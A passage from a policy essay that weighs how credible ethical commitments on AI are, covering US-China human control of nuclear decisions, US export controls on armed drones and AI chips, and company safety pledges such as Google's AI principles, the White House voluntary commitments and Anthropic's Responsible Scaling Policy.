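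Keeping this commitment may not stay easy. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker, which suggests that even a government preparing for a surprise attack wanted people involved. But a government that feared it would have only a minute or two to respond might be tempted to remove them. So far neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have faced that pressure, so their record since Lima is weak evidence of what they would do under it.

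### Why outsiders cannot check the promise

A software change in a command bunker leaves no trace outside it that other countries could collect, unlike the fallout from an atmospheric nuclear test. RSIS describes nuclear command systems as isolated and opaque by design, and their owners have consistently been reluctant to reveal details. That reluctance is reasonable because an enemy who understood the system would have a better chance of disabling it. Even if a government let inspectors read its software, it could install a different version after they left.

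Human control is hard to recognise even when everyone can see the equipment. Suppose an officer has ninety seconds to approve a recommendation and has approved every one in training. A human is in the loop, but an observer could reasonably doubt that the officer controls anything. Two governments could use the phrase "human control" for very different arrangements without either lying.

As long as leaders want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, they will keep a promise of human control whether or not anyone checks, so verification matters little. It matters more for early warning and advice, where leaders have good military reasons to use AI and a rival would most like to know how much they use it.

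### What further agreements could add

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai suggested next steps in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposals. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed them.

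Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes a similar red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems, and also wants to protect energy, finance and healthcare. These proposals would fill a gap, because an army could obey the Lima promise and still let software attack the network that controls its rival's missiles. The victim might notice such an attack, which makes this rule a little easier to check than a rule about what happens inside a government's own bunkers. But the victim would struggle to tell whether a person had ordered the attack or an AI system had malfunctioned.

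Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. A shared definition would do more than any other proposal here to make the existing promise informative. It would be hard to negotiate, because the United States has resisted that phrase in other talks and a precise definition would expose differences that the Lima wording hides.

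Other suggestions deal with accidents. Jiang proposes a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was unauthorised or still under investigation. The two governments took a step in this direction at their September summit in Washington. According to Lonergan, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, which was to meet by November.

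Lonergan prefers to judge these arrangements as confidence-building measures, by whether they make accidental escalation less likely. By that standard, a channel could be useful even if neither side trusted the other's promises. She writes that the arrangements are not arms control, because they have no means of enforcement or verification, don't restrain either country's AI, and leave the balance of power unchanged. An article in Breaking Defense (2025) had urged Trump and Xi to extend the Lima promise to other nuclear powers and to have their governments work out how to verify it.

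The existing military hotline is a discouraging precedent. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials did not answer American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response. That can take days, while a cyberattack by a malfunctioning AI system might leave the other side only minutes to respond.

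Either government could still reveal something about its intentions by using the new channel. A government that reported a failure of its own AI would be admitting a weakness to its main rival, which is a much riskier signal than repeating that humans are in control.

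## Export controls on armed drones and AI chips

Governments gave up very little when they promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. A government that refuses to sell a weapon or a computer chip loses money, and sometimes influence over the buyer. If a rival sells the same thing, the refusal may not protect anybody. Export controls therefore show how much a government values a principle when following it means losing business. The United States has given ethical reasons for its controls on armed drones and advanced AI chips, and it later relaxed parts of both.

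### The drone declaration of 2016

In February 2015 the Obama administration set conditions for selling American military drones abroad. Buyers had to promise to obey international law, use force only where the law allowed it, and not use the drones for unlawful surveillance or violence against their own people. They also had to train operators where appropriate. The administration then tried to turn these conditions into an international standard.

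On 5 October 2016 the United States and 44 other governments issued a one-page declaration on armed drones. It has no legal force. The text, reproduced in CNAS's *Joint Declaration for the Export and Subsequent Use of Armed or Strike-Enabled* (2016), contains five principles:

- International law applies to armed drones as it does to other weapons.
- Exporting them responsibly, in line with existing arms control norms, is important.
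- Exporters should follow the principles of existing export control arrangements and consider whether the buyer has kept its international obligations.
- Voluntary openness about exports is important, where appropriate and with due regard to national security.
- The signatories will keep discussing how states transfer and use these weapons.

The signatories added that none of this should undermine a state's legitimate interest in making, selling or buying armed drones. A government could therefore consider a buyer's terrible record, approve the sale and still say it had followed the declaration. According to Just Security, some commentators complained that the text fell below existing American standards. Rachel Stohl, a drone policy expert at the Stimson Center in Washington, said the declaration was needed but did not set "a high enough bar" (Jensen 2016, *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones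 Trade*).

Forty-eight countries had signed the declaration by the end of October, and the total later reached 53. China and Israel, two of the main suppliers, did not sign, nor did France and the United Arab Emirates, which were important buyers. The Express Tribune's *US, other countries issue declaration on export, use of armed drones* also lists Russia and Brazil as non-signatories. Most of the countries that signed had few or no armed drones to sell, so they gave up very little.

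Israeli manufacturers worried that the United States had designed the text to hurt their industry. American diplomats denied this but could not easily disprove it. Defense News' *Uncertainty at State Department holding up new agreement on armed drones* (2017) quotes official guidance that close allies with strong records on human rights and nonproliferation were more likely to get American drones. An industry lobbyist told the newspaper that signing ought to have "a positive consequence". Such a reward can bring in signatures, but it also gives competitors a reason to suspect that the ethical standard is meant to promote sales.

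### The standards that never appeared

The signatories planned to meet early in 2017 and start writing more detailed standards. After Donald Trump took office, they postponed the meeting until June so that the Americans could decide whether they still supported the project. In March the State Department had so few political appointees that nobody could give its staff clear instructions. Two of its officials admitted to Defense News that the other signatories would follow the United States because it was the only major producer among them.

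The new administration continued to take part, and by June 2018 a core group of Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States was drafting the standards, with Israel and Turkey as observers, according to the Stimson Center's *An Action Plan on U.S. Drone Policy* (2018). The group met in private and had not decided which existing agreement the standards should join. Governments inside and outside the group feared the effort would provide a "veneer of oversight" without controlling anything.

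The group does not appear to have published any finished standards. Its method shared a weakness with the later Political Declaration on military AI, because both depended on continued interest from one government, whose leaders change every four or eight years. China's absence also made the drafting less valuable, since even the strictest text would not have covered the supplier that Washington worried about most.

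### Three rounds of loosening

While its diplomats worked on the standards, the United States relaxed its export rules. In April 2018 the Trump administration replaced the 2015 policy with one that let manufacturers negotiate sales of armed drones directly with foreign governments. Earlier sales had to go through the Pentagon. The new policy also ended the special treatment of unarmed drones that carry laser designators, which mark targets for other aircraft.

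Officials openly cited trade as a reason for the change. A U.S. government fact sheet listed it first among five objectives and promised to "avoid ceding export opportunities to competitors" where the restrictions were unwarranted. The White House blamed "overly restrictive policies" under Obama for Chinese sales in a market that forecasters expected to exceed $50 billion a year within a decade. It complained that China had shown a copy of the American Reaper drone at the Paris Air Show. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, said the change would "level the playing field", according to Arms Control Today's *New Policies Promote Arms, Drone Exports*.

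The administration's 2018 policy kept the four promises that buyers had to make, almost word for word, but hollowed them out slightly by weakening one of the means of checking them. Obama's policy required American officials to carry out enhanced monitoring of how a buyer stored and used its drones. The 2018 policy made that monitoring optional, though buyers of armed drones still had to consult American officials periodically.

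The next obstacle was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary 1987 arrangement through which 35 countries coordinate their exports of missiles and related technology. Members agree to a "strong presumption of denial" for any system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, meaning they should almost always refuse to sell it. The regime's founders were thinking mainly of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, but large drones also meet the definition.

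In 2018 the United States proposed that members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) treat slower drones more leniently, but it did not win the required consensus. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains that the United States went ahead alone in July 2020, treating selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the regime's less restricted category. The affected models included the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* notes that President Biden kept Trump's policy.

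The second Trump administration went further in September 2025, announcing that it would review drone sales case by case, as it does sales of crewed fighter aircraft. This let it avoid the regime's presumption of denial altogether. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* named the United Arab Emirates and countries in Eastern Europe among the likely customers. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reported that the decision could also allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, and that Washington had withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

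Ukraine signed the 2016 declaration, but Saudi Arabia was not among the original signatories. The declaration also asks exporters to consider whether a buyer has kept its international obligations, and UN investigators had reported that Saudi-led air strikes in Yemen might amount to war crimes. The United States may have had sound military reasons for both choices, but the declaration doesn't seem to have influenced either. The United States held back when a sale might have helped a rival's engineers, but not when refusing a sale might have lost business to a rival.

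### Did restraint hand over the market?

Supporters of looser rules argue that the United States gave the market away. Countries that could not get a Reaper bought a similar drone from China, which asked fewer questions about how they would use it. The United States lost the sale and the chance to train the operators, inspect the drones and threaten to withhold spare parts, and civilians in the buyer's wars were no safer.

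SIPRI's data on arms transfers give this argument some support. China delivered about 280 combat drones to 17 countries in the decade to 2022, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France. Jordan, a typical case, asked for American drones, did not get them, and bought Chinese CH-4s.

However, American restraint explains only part of China's success. Chinese drones were also much cheaper, so some buyers would probably have chosen them anyway. Some customers regretted their purchases, including Jordan, which put its CH-4s up for sale in 2019. Turkey also benefited from American restraint, and its manufacturer Baykar had sold the TB2 drone to about 30 countries by 2023. Turkey is an American ally and a member of the MTCR, but the TB2's payload is too small to trigger the regime's strong presumption of denial. American officials usually mentioned Turkish competition less prominently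 than Chinese competition, perhaps because losing a sale to an ally makes a weaker case for changing the rules.

The looser rules of 2018 and 2020 had also led to very few deliveries of armed drones by 2022. This suggests that the old rules were not the only reason buyers went elsewhere. But arms deals take years, so the new rules may still have affected sales.

Advocates of restraint could also reply that the policy was never meant to protect market share. A government may refuse to arm an abusive police force because it doesn't want to take part in the abuse, even if another supplier steps in. By that standard, the Chinese sales were unfortunate but didn't undermine the policy. American officials rarely defended it this way, however. They had presented it as a means of shaping how everyone used drones, and they had few arguments left for it once China was arming the buyers Washington had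 turned down. Lawfare published this criticism as early as 2016, predicting that the joint declaration would do little to slow the spread of armed drones but might hinder American exports.

The Washington Institute (2025) supported the latest change because it would help the United States compete, but noted that the administration had not said clearly which drones it would sell and to whom. A government that sells to more countries can still refuse the worst of them, but without published limits, outsiders cannot tell whether a particular sale follows a principle or is an exception to one.

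### The chip rules of 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment needed to make them. American companies had sold these products to Chinese customers on a large scale, so the United States was giving up substantial sales.

The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) is mostly about weapons. Officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and improve autonomous systems. They also wrote that it was using AI tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The bureau would by default refuse most applications to sell the chips because of risks to American interests, among which it counted promoting human rights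 worldwide.

Human rights were therefore an official ground for the controls, but they did little to determine who could buy the chips. A Chinese hospital faced the same presumption of denial as a company that supplied cameras to the police. The bureau had a practical reason to treat them alike. China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so exporters struggle to find out where a chip will end up. But a rule designed mainly to prevent repression would also have covered less powerful chips, since identifying faces in a crowd takes far less computing power than training a leading AI model.

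The controls grew stricter over the next two years. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded to the 2022 limits by designing slightly weaker chips for China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security lowered the limits to cover these chips and extended the licence requirement to more countries. It also added 13 Chinese chip developers to the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. American companies need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on this list. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need and on more chipmaking equipment.

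### How access became negotiable

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the 2023 limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips in China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and few did.

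Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. This time the government would collect 25 percent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the arrangement as a tariff. Nvidia imports the chips into the United States from a factory in Taiwan, pays the tariff, and then ships them to China. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

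The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review for exporters that meet several conditions.

| Concern | What the exporter must show |
|---|---|
| American supply | The sale will not delay any order from customers in the United States; China and Macau together receive no more than half of what American customers have received |
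| Military use | No military or weapons-related buyer will own the chips or reach them over the internet |
| Hidden users | The buyer screens its customers and names remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places |
| Performance | An independent American laboratory tests chips from every shipment |
| Human rights | Nothing specific, but companies on the Entity List may not take part |

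The bureau said the change was meant to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI and maintain technological superiority. The rule does not contain the phrase "human rights," and its most precise condition, the 50 percent limit, protects the American lead.

Some protection for Chinese citizens remained in practice. The American export regulations define military users broadly enough to include national police and intelligence services. The government had also put several Chinese surveillance companies on the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and the new rule excluded them. But nobody had to ask how an unlisted company would use the chips. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent, whose messaging service WeChat censors political messages. Under the 2022 reasoning, that approval at least warranted discussion.

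The Entity List became negotiable as well. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions to companies that were at least half owned by listed ones, which stopped listed firms from buying through those subsidiaries. Six weeks later it suspended the extension as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earth minerals. According to the Federal Register (2025), the suspension would last until 9 November 2026. It applied even to subsidiaries of companies that Washington had listed over Xinjiang.

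### Whether the ethical ground survived

A defender of the H200 decision could argue that the chip gave China's armed forces less of an advantage in 2026 than it would have in 2022, because Nvidia was by then selling better chips in the United States. This is a reasonable argument about military risk, although the H200 was still a powerful processor. The argument does not apply to repression, because the sale of faster chips elsewhere does not make a camera network less intrusive.

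The 25 percent tariff doesn't address the human rights concern either. It might compensate the American government for a commercial or strategic loss, but it doesn't help people under surveillance, and it gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. Officials dropped human rights from their explanation and added the tariff. If they had instead approved sales to particular buyers they judged safe, without charging for approval, human rights could have remained a standard that some customers met.

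The security justification for export controls held up better. In November 2026 the administration imposed new controls on Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. It now requires a licence for equipment going to any data centre that provides such companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. Data centres already over that limit must obtain a licence within 90 days to keep serving these companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because dealers there might pass them on to China. The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), cites national security and does not mention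 human rights.

American officials relaxed the controls and tightened them again within a year, and gave no ethical reason either time. This is fairly good evidence that human rights never decided the policy. They were an additional reason when the government already wanted to refuse an export.

### China's answer

Chinese officials have argued since 2022 that the chip controls are a way to hold China back. When the first rules appeared, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls to protect its "sci-tech hegemony", and that December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. On 18 October 2023, the day after the United States announced tighter limits, Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt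 supply chains.

American export controls on AI chips give China an argument about fairness. Washington says it leads on responsible norms that everyone should share, and Beijing replies that a country cannot write shared rules while deciding who may buy the chips. This argument appeals to governments that have no quarrel with either power and want AI for their hospitals and schools.

Some American decisions have made China's complaint of discrimination more persuasive. In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips. American partners protested, and the Trump administration never enforced it. The November 2026 rule removes most of it but adds licence requirements for five countries that are not American adversaries. One of them, Singapore, had endorsed the Political Declaration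 on military AI. The new rule exempts qualifying American companies in those five countries, so an American firm's data centre in Malaysia can avoid the licence requirement that a Malaysian firm's must meet. This looks like the discrimination that China complains about, though officials may well trust American companies more to prevent smuggling.

The bargaining over the H20 and H200 also strengthened China's case. A critic can ask why the US would allow the chips to be sold in exchange for a quarter of the price if they really threatened security or human rights.

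China's conduct weakens its complaint. It has restricted exports of rare earths, which other countries need for motors and electronics, and it has kept out the chips that it accused Washington of withholding. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities admitted the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Beijing wanted its companies to depend less on American technology, which may be sensible industrial policy but is hard to reconcile with the claim that American controls violate a right to develop.

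On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not say why. Chinese import limits had already made large sales difficult, and the new American rule had come out only a day or two earlier. Neither government's ethical principles seem to have influenced the decision.

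### What lost sales reveal

Even so, there is a good case that export controls are more believable than declarations. A control legally binds the companies it covers, which face heavy penalties for breaking it. It takes effect at once and costs the country sales every quarter, so it is a costly signal of the instalment kind. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the April 2025 decision on the H20. Its licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which is a rough guide to what a complete refusal costs. Endorsing the Political Declaration has not cost any government a comparable amount.

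This reasoning needs two corrections. Most of the loss falls on companies and their shareholders, while the officials who impose the controls suffer only indirectly, through lower tax revenue and angry lobbying. And supporters of the chip controls don't regard the lost sales as a sacrifice, because they expect the United States to gain more from a lead over China than it loses in revenue. Jensen Huang disagreed about the size of that gain, but he too was arguing about how to stay ahead. In April 2026, as Nvidia's chief executive, he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

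The controls are clear evidence that Washington sees China as a rival. A government that only pretended to worry about Chinese military power would not have given up so much business for so long, and Beijing can reasonably conclude that Washington means to stay ahead. The controls are much weaker evidence of ethical concern. A government that cared deeply about people under surveillance in Xinjiang and one that cared only about beating China would both have blocked the chips in 2022, so an observer could not have told them apart.

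The two governments would behave differently when ethics and rivalry conflict. The first would refuse to sell surveillance equipment to an abusive ally, and would keep refusing to sell it to an abusive rival even after a trade deal. The second would sell in both cases. The H200 decision and the planned drone sales to Saudi Arabia both look more like what the second government would do. Neither is conclusive, since even a principled government sometimes compromises for the sake of an alliance or a truce. But these two decisions are better evidence of whether American export policy rests on human rights than all the controls on China.

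### The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative

The Biden administration once used export controls on ethical grounds against companies from an allied country. In November 2021 it put two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, on the Entity List because they had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against journalists, activists and officials. The listing cost American companies few sales, but it annoyed an ally and did nothing to weaken China, so it is better evidence of concern for human rights than the much more expensive chip controls.

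A month later, at President Biden's first Summit for Democracy, the United States launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative with a few partners. Its members wanted to stop governments from using imported technology, especially surveillance tools, to violate human rights. At the second summit, on 30 March 2023, they adopted a code of conduct. Thompson Hine's *Summit for Democracy Subscribing States Issue Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) lists 24 participating states, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not Israel, a leading exporter of spyware.

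The code applies to exports that a buyer in any country could misuse for serious violations of human rights. DFAT's *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, the version on the Australian foreign ministry's website, states that police have legitimate uses for such technology. The members promised to "make efforts" consistent with their own laws. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023), describes the code as "voluntary, nonbinding". The code does not require members to refuse any particular sale or to report the sales they approve.

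The initiative did change regulation in the United States. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct* (2023) explains that the government made "protecting human rights worldwide" an explicit reason for adding a company to the Entity List. Officials could now list a company for helping to repress people even if it posed no military threat to the United States. This gave the principle some legal weight, though officials still had to choose to use it.

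The initiative appears to have done very little in public since 2023. No government has announced that it is over, and members may still exchange information privately. But the group grew out of summits that Biden started, and his successor did not want to continue them. In the 2023 announcement, the Commerce Department said the United States was putting human rights "at the center of our foreign policy". Less than three years later, the same department set out its terms for selling H200s to China without using that phrase.

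## Company pledges on responsible AI

Companies build most of the AI that governments argue about, and they have made their own ethical promises. They compete for customers, staff and investors, and politicians also tell American companies that the country must stay ahead of China. A company can sometimes win recruits or customers by being stricter than its competitors, but the rivalry between states has mostly given companies a respectable reason to be less strict.

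### Google's refusal to build weapons

In 2017 Google began supplying software for Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. The following spring more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles.

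The principles listed four kinds of applications that Google would not pursue. TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare and spying* (2025) quotes two of them, on weapons designed to hurt people and on surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The other two covered technology likely to cause overall harm and uses that violate international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

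Google's pledge was part of the reason it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion in October 2018. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications. Outsiders would have had trouble detecting a breach of the pledge, but Google's engineers could see what they were building and had already shown that they would protest.

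On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that the company answered questions about the change by pointing to a new blog post by Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They described a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". According to an article in Jewish World Review, they also cited the spread of the technology and a need for companies in democratic countries to serve national security clients. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, which would allow it to build a lawful weapon.

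Google cited the race with authoritarian rivals as a reason to end an ethical commitment, although governments usually cite it as a reason to make one. If democracies should lead because of their values, as Google argued, someone still has to decide what those values forbid, and Google had just deleted its own statement of what they forbid. Wanting to help democratic armies also doesn't explain why the company dropped its refusal to support surveillance that violates international norms.

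The timing suggests China was not the main cause. The Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, so the rivalry between states already existed when Google made its pledge. Google's commercial position had changed more since then. In late 2024 Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, Anthropic agreed to supply them through the software company Palantir, and OpenAI began working with the weapons manufacturer Anduril. Google's staff had also lost some power. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Fortune (2025) noted that the revised principles appeared only weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. None of this proves what Google's executives were thinking, but commercial competition and domestic politics probably mattered at least as much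 as China.

OpenAI had relaxed its own rules a year earlier, in January 2024, when it removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. It still forbade customers to use its tools to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI explained that the old wording seemed to exclude helpful work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon. This was a fair complaint, since a ban on all military use would also stop an army hospital from summarising its records. But the narrower rule also left room for systems to detect and bring down hostile drones, which the original ban would have excluded. OpenAI was working on these with Anduril by December, and described the work as defensive.

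### What companies did after promising the White House

Google and OpenAI each changed a rule they had written alone. In July 2023 they joined Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft in making eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-made images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

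*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 companies. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator, giving one point for sufficient evidence and zero otherwise. They initially agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

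Companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple, which signed last, scored 13. The results varied even more between promises than between companies.

| What companies promised | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | All 16 companies did |
| Help people identify AI-made sound and images | 92% on average; 84% among the eight companies whose models make them |
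| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% on average |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
| Share safety information with the government | Only OpenAI and Anthropic did |
| Help citizens understand the technology | No company did |

Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped sales. Any company wants customers to know what its model can do, and Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on disclosing capabilities to market forces. Companies did badly on security, which is expensive and mostly invisible to customers. This fits the idea that competition strengthens a promise only when buyers notice and value what the company does.

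However, the scores measure what companies published, and a company that guards its model weights has a good reason not to describe how. Some companies may therefore have received zeros for promises they kept without publishing evidence. Other scores were generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot show how many of the promised actions companies would have taken anyway.

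The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten. Fierce competition among leading developers evidently didn't stop these companies from documenting what they did. But they also had larger staffs and more public attention, and the commitments suited their business better. Some of the other signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights required little of them.

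The original wording also contained a loophole. The first seven companies' promises covered models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that released a model slightly weaker than its competitor's best could argue that the promises did not apply. The White House narrowed this loophole in September 2023 by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best.

### The promise to stop, made in Seoul

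At a summit on AI safety in Seoul in May 2024, separate from the summits on military AI, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more signed later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable and how it would avoid them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that level. The companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

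This promise potentially demanded much more than any the White House had obtained, because a company might have to hold back its best product. Publishing the framework was the easy part, and anyone could check whether a company had done it. Even so, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve published frameworks ten months after the deadline. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

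Three of the six, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, are Chinese. The Future of Life Institute points out in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that China already regulates advanced AI, so Chinese companies rely less on public promises about how they will govern themselves. They therefore do not necessarily face fewer limits than their American competitors.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks against risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. They grant that low scores may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, they found that many of the commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them.

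The central promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous, has fared worst. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that an expert panel reviewed the leading companies for the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The companies were rewriting the promise as their models approached the point at which it might have required them to pause.

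### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. It also hoped to start what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. In an account of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the policy pushed Anthropic's engineers to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

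Anthropic seems to have followed the letter of that policy for the most part. In October 2024 it admitted on a page of updates to a few lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. A change in May 2025 is harder to dismiss. Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it announced that it was putting the standard into effect. It argued that the risks in question did not call for such protection. That may be right, but narrowing a standard just before having to meet it is a common way to hollow out a commitment.

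The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic divided the policy into measures it would take regardless of what its competitors did and recommendations it would follow only if the whole industry did. The promise to pause became one of the conditional recommendations. An Anthropic executive told TIME, according to Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguard.

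An appendix to the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains three conditional promises. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive price or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
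| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models contain the risk | To match their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's appendix leaves out the situation in the last row, where a race is most dangerous. That situation is also likely, since Amodei writes that American companies at the front are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not promised to. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and outsiders will usually know even less.

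Other companies use similar conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's 2026 condition had a precedent in a footnote to its October 2024 policy, which allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

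Conditional promises can be more believable than absolute ones. Few people expected a company to shut down its main business while its competitors carried on, so a promise to do so revealed little. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regrets that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but thinks dropping them openly showed more integrity than quietly breaking them would have. Outsiders can learn more from the revised policy about what Anthropic would do, but the policy puts less pressure on Anthropic to act against its own preferences.

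### A delay that no policy required

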